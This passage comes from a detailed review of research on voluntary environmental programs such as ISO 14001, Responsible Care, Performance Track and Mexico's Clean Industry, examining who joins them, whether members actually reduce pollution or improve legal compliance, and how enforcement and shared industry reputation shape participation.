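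They tested this on 7,899 American manufacturing plants, 7% of which had certified by 2002. To estimate distance, they identified the industry that bought the most from each plant's industry, then measured how far the plant was from the nearest member of that industry. The table shows the chance of certification, calculated from their model, for a plant that would otherwise have a 7% chance. Each row except the last changes one characteristic by one standard deviation.

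| Plant | Chance of certifying |
|---|---|
| Typical | 7% |
| Farther from its buyers | 8% |
| In an industry that exports more | 8% |
| Dirtier than its industry peers | 8% |
| Larger | 10% |
| Supplies carmakers | 27% |

Distance and exports had the expected effects, but customer demands mattered far more. Ford, GM and Toyota had announced that they would favor certified suppliers.

Carmakers' suppliers were much more likely to certify, but no more likely to have a working environmental management system. Plants under more pressure from state regulators were more likely to have a system, but no more likely to get a certificate. King and colleagues suggest that regulators can see for themselves whether a plant has a system, while customers have to rely on the certificate.

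To identify plants with working environmental management systems, King and colleagues used a question in the Toxics Release Inventory about how plants found ways to reduce waste. They counted a plant as having a system if the ideas came from sources such as internal audits or a formal program for employee suggestions. About 48% of the yearly records met this test. In their model, if a plant has a 48% chance of having a system, certification raises that chance to about 60%.

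Every certified plant should have a system, so the 60% figure means either the measure misses many real systems or some certified plants weren't using theirs. King and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would miss a plant that had already made improvements and had nothing new to report. Either way, a certificate gives a buyer some evidence that a system exists, but no assurance that the plant is clean.

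### Cleaner or dirtier than whom?

King and colleagues found that certified plants were dirtier than their peers, a mild case of adverse selection. They compared each plant's toxicity-weighted waste with the amount expected for its size and industry, much as King and Lenox had done for Responsible Care. Certified plants scored 0.18 standard deviations worse than other plants. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average certified plant was dirtier than about 57% of its peers.

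Dirtier plants were more likely to have a management system, and among plants that already had one, the dirtier ones were more likely to certify. King and colleagues suggest that dirtier plants needed the system more, and then had more need to tell customers they were trying to improve.

In Potoski and Prakash's data on 3,709 plants, too, those with low toxicity-weighted emissions were the least likely to certify, even after allowing for industry and number of employees. Moderate and heavy polluters were about equally likely to certify. But when plants were compared by how often they broke air pollution rules, those with mixed records were the most likely to certify. A plant that had broken the rules about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8% chance of certifying, compared with about 1% for plants that had always complied or never had. Perhaps the most compliant plants had little to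 gain from a certificate, and the least compliant would have found the work too expensive.

By contrast, Toffel (2006), in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, studied pollution at thousands of American manufacturing plants and found that ISO 14001 had attracted companies with better environmental performance. But Toffel warns that the size and significance of the results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance.

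The choice of comparison group could produce this kind of disagreement. EPA-funded research found that certified plants were poor performers within their industry but cleaner than their company's other plants. They also tended to be in cleaner industries. A plant can be the cleanest of its company's five plants and still be dirtier than most of its competitors, so a study could correctly describe it as either clean or dirty.

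For a buyer choosing between two suppliers of the same part, the relevant comparison is between plants in the same industry. The evidence suggests that certified plants are dirtier than others in their industry, but the difference is so small that the certificate is almost no help in telling which supplier pollutes less.

In testimony to Congress in 1996, some members of the committee that wrote the standard said that certification would separate companies committed to environmental excellence from those doing the bare minimum. King and colleagues explain why it might not, using economist Michael Spence's argument about college degrees. A degree can identify productive workers even if college teaches them nothing, provided that less productive workers decide it isn't worth the money and effort. But a management standard that helps poor performers improve gives them a reason to certify too,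 so certification no longer identifies the good performers.

### Legal compliance

Potoski and Prakash mainly asked whether certified plants spent less time breaking air pollution law. They studied 3,709 plants, all major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 (4%) had certified by the end of 2001. For each plant, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance. Regulators usually list a plant this way only after a warning and several further steps, so the listing indicates a fairly serious problem.

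Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points. That is about 28 days a year, though they round it to 25 days. The 95% range is about 4 to 52 days.

Most of this estimate comes from the correction for self-selection. According to the paper's text, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a difference of 4 days a year. The corrected estimate therefore implies that certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time if they had not certified, much more than the other plants were. This is possible, because certified plants were larger and regulators had inspected them more often, but the data can't confirm it directly.

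Those two averages also conflict with the paper's summary statistics, which give an average of 11.4% for all plants. Since 96% of the plants were uncertified, their average can't be as high as 12.5%. The numbers would fit if the text had swapped the two groups. In that case, certified plants spent slightly more time out of compliance than others, and the whole estimated benefit depends on the statistical adjustments. Potoski and Prakash report that they got the same result with several other kinds of model, which is somewhat reassuring.

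The correction uses a plant's past emissions as an instrument, assuming that emissions affect compliance only by making a plant more likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by saying that air pollution rules mostly specify equipment and record-keeping rather than how much a plant may emit. But a plant that emits more may have more equipment that can break down and more permit conditions to violate. Potoski and Prakash found that their result did not depend on this assumption, but without it the correction relies on the exact shape of the statistical distributions, which is hard to check.

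Regulators' attitudes could also have affected the outcome. Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine state and federal regulators, who all saw certification as a sign of some commitment to the environment. One called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" of its kind but added that very few regulators would give certified plants an automatic pass. The study accounts for inspections in 1995 and 1996 but not in 2000 and 2001, when it measured compliance. If regulators inspected certified plants less often in those years, they would have found fewer violations even if the plants had not changed.

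Plants with some past violations seemed to benefit slightly more than plants with perfect records, with an estimated reduction of 7.7 percentage points compared with 6.5. The difference is far too small to be reliable, but its direction makes sense because a plant that already complies has little to gain.

Potoski and Prakash also cite a 2000 study by Dasgupta, Hettige and Wheeler, who found that Mexican factories that adopted practices like those in ISO 14001 reported better compliance with the law. This result concerns the practices, whether or not a factory was certified, and relies on the factories' own reports.

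### Emissions

A plant can obey the law and still pollute heavily, so better compliance doesn't necessarily mean lower emissions. *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), a companion study of more than 3,000 American plants, found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Toffel also found that plants improved further after certification. The same warning about how much the results varied applies to his finding.

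King and colleagues tried to separate the effect of having a management system from the effect of certifying it. They compared each plant with itself over time and estimated how its relative performance changed in the following year.

| | Estimated improvement (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Having a management system | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Being certified | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |

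King and colleagues concluded that having an environmental management system was associated with improvement, but that they had no significant evidence of a benefit from certification itself. The two estimates are closer than this conclusion suggests, and the result leaves open whether certification helped. The estimate of what certification adds to having a system is right at the edge of the usual 5% significance level, but the researchers required the 1% level because their sample was so large. They also caution that most plants had been certified too briefly for a benefit to show clearly.

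Some of the better results in other studies may come from the management system rather than the certificate. King and colleagues point out that Potoski and Prakash's emissions study did not separate plants that adopted a system from plants that certified one. Some of the improvement it attributed to certification could therefore have come from the system, including systems that plants had before ISO 14001 existed.

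The benefit may also be limited to the heaviest polluters. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu studied American makers of transportation equipment and estimated the effect of certification at low- and high-releasing plants separately. Certification significantly reduced on-site toxic releases only among the 10% of plants that released the most. It did not reduce the toxic waste that plants sent elsewhere. The benefit could still remove a lot of pollution, because those plants release so much, but a study of only the typical plant would miss it. Responsible Care may have had a similar pattern in the 1990s.

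Swedish evidence is less encouraging. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016) compared certified and uncertified manufacturers in six environmental areas and found no significant difference in how their rates of improvement changed. Certified firms may have done better on energy use and waste, and uncertified firms on air emissions.

Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. In their earlier study, they declined to claim that the standard would work as well under weaker laws. Results from plants under the Clean Air Act may therefore be a poor guide to what certification does in other countries.

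The American findings on emissions also depend on plants' own reports. A new management system may change how a plant measures its waste, so certification could alter the reported figures even if true emissions stayed the same.

### Certified on paper only

Two plants with the same certificate may use their environmental management systems very differently. One may check its waste figures every week and change its process when they rise, while the other may only update its paperwork shortly before an audit. Researchers call the second case symbolic adoption, in which a company uses the certificate to look responsible without much commitment.

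*Does Symbolism Benefit Environmental and Business Performance* (Ferrón-Vílchez, 2016) reviews earlier research that found large differences in how plants put ISO 14001 into practice, with some doing only the minimum needed to pass. In a 2007 study, Olivier Boiral described companies that followed the standard superficially, under strong outside pressure and with little involvement from employees.

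Ferrón-Vílchez tested whether these differences mattered, using an OECD survey of 1,214 manufacturers in seven countries. The study grouped companies by whether they were certified and how many of their environmental impacts they monitored.

| | Monitors few impacts or none | Monitors many impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Not certified | "Passive" | "Invisible" |
| Certified | "Symbolic" | "Factual" |

Certified companies showed real improvement in environmental and business performance only when they monitored many impacts. This supports the concern about symbolic adoption, because a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which companies monitor broadly.

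The number of impacts a company monitors is an imperfect measure of how it uses its system day to day. Ferrón-Vílchez would class a company as symbolic if it monitored only its two most serious impacts, even if it acted on them constantly. A company could also record a dozen impacts and ignore them all. The data also come from a survey, so companies that like to present themselves well may have overstated both their monitoring and their improvement. Ferrón-Vílchez corrected for self-selection into the four groups, but that wouldn't remove this bias.

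Data on plants' environmental management systems are hard to collect. Darnall and Kim (2012), in *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements*, studied plants in seven countries in North America, Europe and Japan. They explain that there is little public information about which plants have these systems, and that gathering data on individual plants in several countries is expensive. Researchers can easily find certified plants on public lists, but plants that run a good system without a certificate are much harder to find. Comparing the two groups would show what the certificate adds.

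### Early and late adopters

The main American studies cover the first plants to certify. King and colleagues' certification records end in 2002, and Potoski and Prakash's end in 2001. In 2001, the United States had 1,645 certified sites and the world had about 36,000, a small fraction of today's total.

According to research that Ferrón-Vílchez cites, early adopters of ISO 14001 mainly wanted to run their operations more efficiently, while later ones may have cared more about appearing legitimate. King and colleagues also expected the mix of adopters to change as the standard spread, because companies that had seen no need for a certificate would come under pressure to get one.

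If that happened, the average benefit of certification has probably fallen since 2001, as more companies have certified to satisfy a customer. The effect of customer demands on who certifies is less predictable. When a carmaker requires certificates from all its suppliers, clean and dirty plants both have to get them, so adverse selection may weaken. However, *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* found that suppliers facing such demands were more likely to certify if they had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory.

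### Did outside audits make ISO 14001 work better than Responsible Care?

Toffel contrasts the good results for ISO 14001 with the poor results for programs without independent verification, and suggests that verification may be necessary for a program to work. Potoski and Prakash similarly think that management systems help plants that break the law out of ignorance, and that audits discourage plants from deliberately neglecting their duties. Managers and regulators often mentioned the value of audits in interviews. But Potoski and Prakash describe this explanation as a conjecture, and their study doesn't test it.

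Responsible Care later provided a more direct test, when its association made outside audits mandatory. The studies of that change detected no improvement. Some members met the requirement with RC14001, which includes all of ISO 14001, so if audits were the main reason for ISO 14001's better results, Responsible Care should have shown some benefit too. That benefit might have been too small for the studies to detect.

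The two programs' results are also hard to compare because researchers measured different things.

| Outcome | Responsible Care after outside audits | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution | No detectable average effect | Larger cuts in some American studies, no significant difference in Sweden |
| Legal compliance | Not measured in the audit studies | Better in one American study |
| Serious accidents | No detectable effect | Not measured in these studies |

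Pollution is the only outcome with results for both ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, and ISO 14001's advantage on it is modest and inconsistent. ISO 14001's clearest success is in legal compliance, for which there are no comparable results for Responsible Care. Audited members of Responsible Care might also have complied better with the law without cutting their emissions.

King and Lenox studied both programs using similar measures, so their results offer a fairer comparison. With fixed effects, plants in the unaudited Responsible Care program improved at almost the same rate as others, while the estimate for ISO 14001 certification was slightly positive. This favors ISO 14001, but the margins of error overlap. The studies also cover different years and industries, and the later one measured all the toxic waste plants generated, not only their emissions.

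King and colleagues found that Responsible Care membership raised a typical plant's chance of having a working management system from about 42% to 50%, at a time when the program did not require outside audits. Members therefore did not simply ignore the practices they had promised to adopt. If they had systems and still failed to cut their emissions, the lack of audits is at most part of the explanation. Audited systems may have been better, but these studies can't compare their quality.

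The programs differed in more than audits. Responsible Care came with trade association membership and covered all of a company's chemical plants. ISO 14001 plants mostly certified one at a time, often because a customer wanted it, and a plant that lost its certificate could lose business. That commercial pressure might explain ISO 14001's better results just as well as audits do. But customers can apply this pressure only if the certificate is credible, so audits may matter mainly because they let customers enforce their demands.

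## What happened in other voluntary programs, and what do reviews of the whole field find?

The three best-known programs are fairly typical. In most other voluntary programs that researchers have studied, members improved only slightly faster than similar companies outside, or no faster, and several of those programs also attracted large or heavily polluting members. The 33/50 program is unusual mainly because some estimates of its effect are so large. Energy and climate programs usually changed members' performance by about 5% or less.

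Researchers have studied only a small share of these programs. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash 2016) estimates that American state and federal governments run as many as 200 and that more than 300 exist in the European Union. The most recent statistical review covers 23 programs. A program is much easier to study if somebody kept data on both members and non-members, so the studied programs may not represent the rest.

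### Sustainable Slopes

The American ski areas' trade association founded Sustainable Slopes in 2000 as an environmental charter that resorts could sign. By 2005, 178 resorts had signed it, according to *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes* in the trade magazine SAM. The program had no outside oversight, specific performance standards or sanctions, according to research by Jorge Rivera and Peter deLeon described in High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*.

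Rivera, deLeon and Koerber compared member ski resorts with other resorts over the program's first five years. According to a summary by Griffiths and colleagues, the two groups' environmental performance did not differ. This doesn't quite prove that the program had no effect, because if members started out worse, they would have had to improve faster to catch up. But the program's logo would not have helped skiers find a cleaner resort.

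In 2005 the National Ski Areas Association (NSAA) was considering membership tiers to recognize better performers. It now offers badges for particular topics, and its *Sustainable Slopes* lists more than 200 members.

### Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative

Ohio started the Tox-Minus Initiative to shed its reputation as one of the most polluted states. The state invited 100 large emitters and gave them a month to commit. Forty-four joined, along with nine plants that had not been invited.

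It is unclear whether joining reduced emissions. In the model that Griffiths and colleagues trust most, joining was associated with emissions about 579,000 pounds a year lower than expected. But that estimate applies only to the seven members in the sample that joined without an invitation. For invited plants, the same model implies a difference of about 182,000 pounds between those that joined and those that declined. When the researchers compared percentages, joining had no significant effect.

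Members did better on pollutants covered by the Clean Air Act, cutting them by more than non-members did in both pounds and percentages, although the percentage result was significant only at the looser 10% level. Members may have concentrated on the emissions that regulators were already watching. All 53 members sent information for the state's first progress report, but only 42 did for the second.

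### Climate Wise and the 1605(b) registry

In 1993 EPA launched Climate Wise, which asked industrial companies to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, choose ways to cut them and report their progress. The Department of Energy's registry, known as 1605(b) after the section of the 1992 law that created it, asked companies only to report.

In *Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used confidential Census data through 2001 to match manufacturers in each program with similar ones outside it, then compared what plants spent on fuel and electricity.

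Members of 1605(b) spent about 4% to 8% less on electricity than the comparison plants, and the difference lasted at least three years. Many of them also belonged to other government programs, which may explain some of the difference. Climate Wise members spent slightly more on electricity at first, but that difference disappeared after two years. The researchers discounted the early increase and concluded that Climate Wise had at most a negligible effect. Griffiths and colleagues describe the same research as finding a temporary improvement, which doesn't match the researchers' own account. Neither program detectably reduced direct emissions from burning fossil fuels.

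These figures measure spending rather than emissions, so a plant that negotiated a lower electricity rate would look more efficient. Still, the data came from the Census Bureau, not from reports companies wrote to show their progress.

In a 2011 study of the registry, cited by Coglianese and Nash, Kim and Lyon found that non-participants' emissions fell, while participants' emissions rose even as they reported reductions to the government. Kim and Lyon called this "highly selective reporting." A company could report its successful projects and leave out the rest of its operations.

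### Performance Track

EPA's National Environmental Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009, tried to admit only good performers. A facility needed a clean compliance record, an environmental management system, goals that went beyond the law, and a record of engaging with its community. In return, EPA publicly called it a top performer, gave it low priority for routine inspections, and relaxed some of its paperwork requirements.

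*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash 2014) reports that EPA accepted 783 of 1,044 applications, often after helping applicants correct them. EPA's review of the written applications also missed problems. When EPA visited 24 members in 2003, it found that 15 had substandard management systems. It then required applicants to get outside certification of their systems, and these problems became less common.

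It is hard to tell whether members performed better than their peers. EPA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, compared a random sample of members with their industries. Of the 27 members with data on toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average, and 22 of 35 had better compliance records than average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a few very large emitters can raise an industry's average so far that most of its plants fall below it.

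Another comparison ranked 129 members against all plants in the Toxics Release Inventory by the estimated health risk from their releases. About 64% of the members were in the riskier half. But the ranking did not adjust for a plant's size or industry, so a large plant near a city could rank as high-risk even if it was well run.

EPA couldn't settle the question because it collected no comparable data on facilities that didn't apply. Coglianese and Nash interviewed managers at five member facilities and five similar facilities outside the program, and surveyed facilities in four industries. Members were more eager than nonmembers to show outsiders their environmental work, and *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, in The Regulatory Review, calls them "organizational extroverts." Managers at the similar facilities also took environmental protection seriously but saw the program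 as a costly distraction from running a plant.

Nobody showed that Performance Track caused its members to improve. EPA added up the improvements members reported but did not compare them with what other facilities achieved over the same years. The Inspector General found that only two of 30 members had met all their commitments in a three-year cycle. EPA replied that members had met more than half of the individual commitments and that some goals were deliberately ambitious. The program had 547 members when it closed, including 37 post offices.

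A similar program run by the US workplace safety regulator had some of the same problems. According to Coglianese and Nash, Congress's audit office found that 12% of the program's supposedly exemplary worksites had at least one injury or illness rate above their industry's average.

### Mexico's Clean Industry program

Mexico's environmental enforcement agency introduced the Clean Industry program in 1994. A plant pays for a private audit, fixes whatever the auditor finds and receives a certificate that exempts it from inspections for at least two years. The program requires only that plants obey existing law. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) reports that the number of certified plants grew from 228 in 2000 to 2,568 in 2007.

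Certified plants tended to be larger and to sell to foreign customers or the government. Coglianese and Nash report that Blackman and colleagues found the program also attracted dirtier plants that had paid fines, although another study found that the amount of past fines did not predict certification. Foster and Gutierrez conclude that, within each industry, the plants that certified were those that could comply most cheaply. These findings can all be true. Certification was common in industries where compliance is expensive, such as cement and explosives, but a cement plant that certified could still be cheaper to clean up than its competitors.

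After their exemption from inspections ended, certified plants were as likely to be fined as other plants. Their past fines suggest that they would otherwise have broken the law more often, so this may be an improvement.

Foster and Gutierrez looked for changes in pollution using satellite estimates of particles in the air, which don't depend on what plants report. After accounting for changes in inspections, they found that certification had little or no effect on pollution. They argue that the program nevertheless reduced pollution overall, because it helped inspectors decide which plants to visit.

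In their model, a plant without a certificate obeys the law if

cost of complying < chance of inspection × fine

If the fine is $100,000 and the chance of inspection is 20%, a plant will comply if doing so costs less than $20,000. If inspectors then stop visiting certified plants and raise the chance of inspection for the others to 30%, plants that can comply for less than $30,000 will do so too. The program would then cut pollution mainly among non-members, so comparing members with non-members would miss this improvement.

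The evidence for this benefit is indirect, because a satellite reading for one zip code can include pollution from many sources, and the conclusion about total emissions depends on the model as well as the measurements. But a program could plausibly be useful in this way even if its members hardly change.

### Utilities, metal finishers and contaminated land

Studies of several other American programs give similarly mixed results. The Climate Challenge asked electric utilities to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, but researchers found that members did not cut their emissions more than non-members did. There is some evidence that late joiners relied on the efforts of early joiners.

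An earlier study by Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton found that members of EPA's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers did not improve faster than non-members at first but made larger gains in later years. The threat of regulation helped explain the improvements in both groups. Another study, which Coglianese and Nash cite, found that most of the gains came before the program started.

Oregon's two voluntary programs for cleaning up contaminated land attracted highly contaminated sites as well as mildly contaminated ones. Griffiths and colleagues cite research that found regulatory pressure played a major role in persuading owners to take part.

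A program's membership can also change because companies leave. *Join In... and Drop Out?* (Callery, 2021) studied CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which companies report their effects on the climate. Companies that were more transparent and put in more effort were more likely to stay. If those companies also perform better, members' average performance could rise just because other companies leave.

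### Seven case studies with small effects

Morgenstern and Pizer edited a book of seven case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, and summarize the results in *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* (Resources). The estimated effects range from zero to 28%. Those for the energy and climate programs were all below 10%, and typically closer to 5%.

| Program | Estimated effect beyond what would have happened anyway |
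|---|---|
| 33/50, United States | Up to 28% |
| Energy efficiency agreements, Denmark | 2% to 8% |
| Household energy programs, California | Several percent in at least two of three programs |
| Climate Change Agreements, United Kingdom | Modest |
| Keidanren industry plan, Japan | Uncertain because of an economic slowdown |
| Climate Wise, United States | Little or none |
| Cement industry pledge, Germany | Little or none |

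The 28% figure is uncertain. It matches Coglianese and Nash's description of Khanna and Damon's study of 33/50, but Innes and Sam report a much lower estimate from the same study. Morgenstern and Pizer themselves note that a later study linked participation to higher emissions.

Morgenstern and Pizer suggest that toxic releases may have been easier to cut than greenhouse gases. Companies had largely ignored toxic releases until the 1980s, but they had always paid for energy and so had already looked for ways to use less of it. Only one of the seven programs dealt with toxics, so the case studies can't test this explanation.

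Stronger incentives affected how many companies joined more than how much each one improved. Danish companies that signed an agreement received a tax rebate, which they had to repay if they broke the agreement. Almost all eligible sites in the United Kingdom took part, and they produced nearly 44% of the country's industrial emissions. A 5% cut at those sites would have reduced total industrial emissions by about 2%.

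The seven case studies are detailed enough to show how each program worked, but the editors chose them as representative examples rather than at random. The studies also use different methods and measure different outcomes, so an average of their results would mean little.

### Reviews that pool many studies

A meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies covering more than 30,000 companies. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), the meta-analysis found that participants did worse than nonparticipants. This supports the finding from Responsible Care that membership does not guarantee improvement, and suggests the problem is not limited to one industry.

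Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias they share. If several of them didn't correct for self-selection, their average will be biased too. An average can also hide differences between programs. Averaging a 20% reduction from 33/50 with a 16% increase from Responsible Care would give a 2% reduction.

In *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Coglianese and Borck (2009) reviewed the literature without calculating an average effect. In their framework, a program's total effect depends on how many companies join, how much each one changes, and any effect on non-members. Coglianese and Nash applied this framework in 2016 and concluded that most programs attract only a small fraction of eligible companies and have small effects on those that join. In most cases, they could barely distinguish the improvements from what would probably have happened anyway. A review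 of this kind can weigh the quality of each study, but its conclusion depends partly on the reviewers' judgment.

Two newer meta-analyses cover much more evidence. Tashman and colleagues (2021) combined 127 studies of why companies join 23 programs and found that strictly governed programs tended to attract highly visible and profitable companies. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of what happened to participants, also in 23 programs, and found that how well a program was governed determined whether it improved its members' environmental performance.

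The 2024 result suggests that earlier reviews may have found so little because they mixed strict programs with lax ones. But it doesn't prove that stricter rules caused the better results. The 2021 analysis found that strict programs attract different companies, and visible, profitable companies might have improved more under any rules. When Responsible Care tightened its rules for existing members, researchers detected no improvement.

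The evidence on product labels is similarly thin. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* identifies 37 studies, of which only 14 used methods likely to produce credible results. Six of those 14 found environmental or socioeconomic benefits. Flankova (2022) adds that research on voluntary environmental initiatives has concentrated on a few developed economies, so even the large meta-analyses may provide little evidence about programs elsewhere.

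### Every program compared

The last column rates the evidence about a program's effect, not about who joined. "Moderate" means at least one study had a credible comparison group and its main conclusion is reasonably secure. "Weak" means the result depends heavily on one doubtful method, or studies conflict.

| Program | Who joined | Program effect | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, self-assessed | Larger companies, dirtier than others in their industries | No reduction in typical plants' emissions, possibly an increase; probably fewer accidents | Moderate for emissions, weak for accidents |
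| Responsible Care, audited | Mostly existing members | No detectable change in emissions or accidents | Moderate for emissions, weak for accidents |
| 33/50 | Large companies with large releases | Probably some reduction at participating plants, perhaps around 20% | Weak, because studies conflict |
| ISO 14001 | Probably plants slightly dirtier than their industry peers, though one large study disagrees | Better legal compliance in one study; modest and inconsistent cuts in emissions | Weak to moderate |
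| State pollution-prevention programs | Not measured; researchers compared states | About 10% to 15% lower releases at the average plant | Moderate, from one study |
| Sustainable Slopes | 178 ski areas by 2005 | No difference from other resorts after five years | Weak |
| Tox-Minus | Heavy emitters, most of them invited | Unclear; the invitation may have mattered more than joining | Weak |
| Climate Wise | Industrial companies | Negligible | Moderate |
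| 1605(b) registry | Manufacturers and other organizations | 4% to 8% lower electricity spending at manufacturers, but rising emissions among participants in another study | Weak |
| Climate Challenge | Electric utilities | No extra reduction found | Weak |
| Strategic Goals Program | Metal finishers | Possible gains in later years | Weak |
| Performance Track | Facilities that passed a compliance check and were keen to publicize their work | Unknown | None with a usable comparison |
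| Clean Industry, Mexico | Larger plants, often exporters, that could comply more cheaply than their competitors | Little direct effect; possible cuts at other plants through better-aimed inspections | Weak to moderate |

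## What decides whether good or poor performers join?

Poor performers tend to join when membership protects them and nobody makes them meet the program's standards. Good performers are more likely to join when the program enforces its standards and outsiders value membership more as a result. This explanation fits the main programs fairly well, but the most direct test of it compares only four programs.

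### An illustration with two companies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program costs each member 5 in fees and staff time. Membership is worth 4 to a clean company and 7 to a dirty one that needs protection from critics and lawsuits. The clean company would lose 1 by joining and the dirty one would gain 2, so only the dirty company joins.

The program then starts to enforce a standard. The clean company already meets it, but the dirty one would have to spend 8 more. Outsiders now trust members more, which raises the value of membership by 3 for each company.

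| | Clean company | Dirty company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining without enforcement | 4 − 5 = −1 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Gain from joining with enforcement | 7 − 5 = 2 | 10 − 5 − 8 = −3 |

Now only the clean company joins. With enforcement alone, and outsiders valuing membership no more than before, the clean company would still have lost 1 by joining, and the program would have had no members.

The dirty company might also join and ignore the standard, which saves it the extra 8 but risks expulsion. If expulsion wipes out the value of membership, this still pays on average as long as the chance of expulsion, p, is below 50%:

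10 × (1 − p) − 5 > 0

If the program also named the companies it expelled, and each lost 5 from the bad publicity, a company would gain from cheating only if its chance of expulsion was below a third. A program that catches few cheats can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough.

Barnett and King list similar conditions under which membership reliably indicates quality. Joining must be worthwhile for good performers but too burdensome for poor ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual companies.

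### Four trade associations

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarizes a 2003 study in which Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programs, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one program was more likely to attract heavier polluters, while another was more likely to attract cleaner companies. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox and Nash "speculate" that this explains the difference.

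The study's 4,000 companies provide a good deal of evidence about who joined each program, but it has only four programs to compare when explaining why they attracted different companies. If two of the four programs expelled members and two avoided adverse selection, they would be the same two by chance one time in six.

Nash describes how four programs in these industries, probably the same four, treated members that fell behind. The forestry and chemical distributors' associations expelled members, while Responsible Care and the textile program relied on milder pressure.

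The distributors' association has the best-documented enforcement record. In 1992 it suspended several companies that missed the deadline for their first self-assessment, and all of them later met the requirements and rejoined. In 1995 it ended the memberships of three companies that refused to let an outside firm review their written policies. It also ended the memberships of nine more that refused the on-site audits it voted to require in 1998.

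The 12 companies that lost their memberships had refused to let anyone check them, but they weren't necessarily poor performers. A company with poor performance to hide has a reason to refuse an audit, but so does a small company that can't afford one. By April 2000 auditors had carried out more than 120 reviews and found only three companies that needed a second one. The worst performers may have already left, or the audits may have been easy to pass. The association also kept the names of the expelled companies secret, which made expulsion less damaging to them.

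The demands of customers and suppliers may explain why programs attracted different companies just as well as expulsion does. Chemical manufacturers were already inspecting their distributors to satisfy Responsible Care, each with its own procedure, so many distributors welcomed a single audit. The textile association created its program to set members apart from cheap imports, and the companies that adopted it tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. Programs could attract different kinds of companies even if none ever expelled anyone, because a program that helps companies stand out should appeal most to good performers, while one that helps them blend in should appeal most to poor ones.

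Tashman and colleagues found that strict programs attract visible and profitable companies. This is consistent with Lenox and Nash's explanation, but such companies aren't necessarily clean.

### Protecting a shared reputation

Companies may also join to protect their industry's reputation. Barnett and King measured how much one company's accident hurts the others by studying the stock prices of 735 companies with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. They looked at how far each stock moved from its expected value over five days.

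| Period | Typical loss to other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before the Bhopal disaster | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

The improvement was mainly in how accidents at member companies affected other companies. Before the program, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. Afterward, it cost them about 0.3 points less. Barnett and King suggest that plant tours, contact with local officials and faster communication after accidents reassured outsiders.

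But membership gave a company's own stock no extra protection when another company had an accident, so companies outside the program benefited just as much from members' efforts. Shared reputation therefore better explains why an industry would want a program than why any one company would join. It particularly benefits companies with a large stake in the industry, whether they are clean or dirty.

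The stock price estimates are less precise than a sample of more than 30,000 observations would suggest, because hundreds of those observations record reactions to the same accident and so aren't independent. Also, only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, probably from a handful of accidents. Barnett and King take no position on whether losses this small led companies to create the program, though they think companies feared larger accidents.

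A program can do little about companies that never join. ICIS's *NACD* (2014) reports that disasters at Freedom Industries and West Fertilizer hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, although neither company belonged to the manufacturers' or the distributors' association.

### Keeping a useful program alive

If outsiders get the same protection for free, it is puzzling that companies stay in the program. Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) tests two explanations using ten years of data on the chemical industry. Members might receive a benefit that others don't, or they might be paying to sustain a program that helps everyone. The evidence fits the second.

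A company can gain by paying to join a program that benefits its whole industry if the program might otherwise collapse. Suppose a program needs ten members to survive, its survival is worth 8 to every company in the industry, and membership costs 5. If nine companies have joined, the tenth gains 3 by joining, because the program would fail without it. None of the ten wants to leave, since leaving would save 5 but lose 8. An eleventh company has no reason to join, because it already gets the 8 without paying.

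In a real industry, the largest companies are likely to be the ones that sustain a program. In the 2003 paper, Lenox divides companies into four groups by whether they join and whether they make a real effort.

| | Outside the program | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| Real effort | "Loners," such as highly visible or foreign companies | "Leaders," such as Dow and DuPont |
| Little effort | "Free riders," often small or with little chemical production | "Laggards," often dirtier companies in dirtier lines of business |

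These groups are hypothetical, because the studies behind them measured pollution and membership rather than effort. But they show how a program could include some of an industry's most careful companies and still have members that are dirtier than average. The leaders might tolerate the laggards because they benefit more from a flawed program than from none, or because expelling members could hurt the program's credibility if it needs a minimum number of them.

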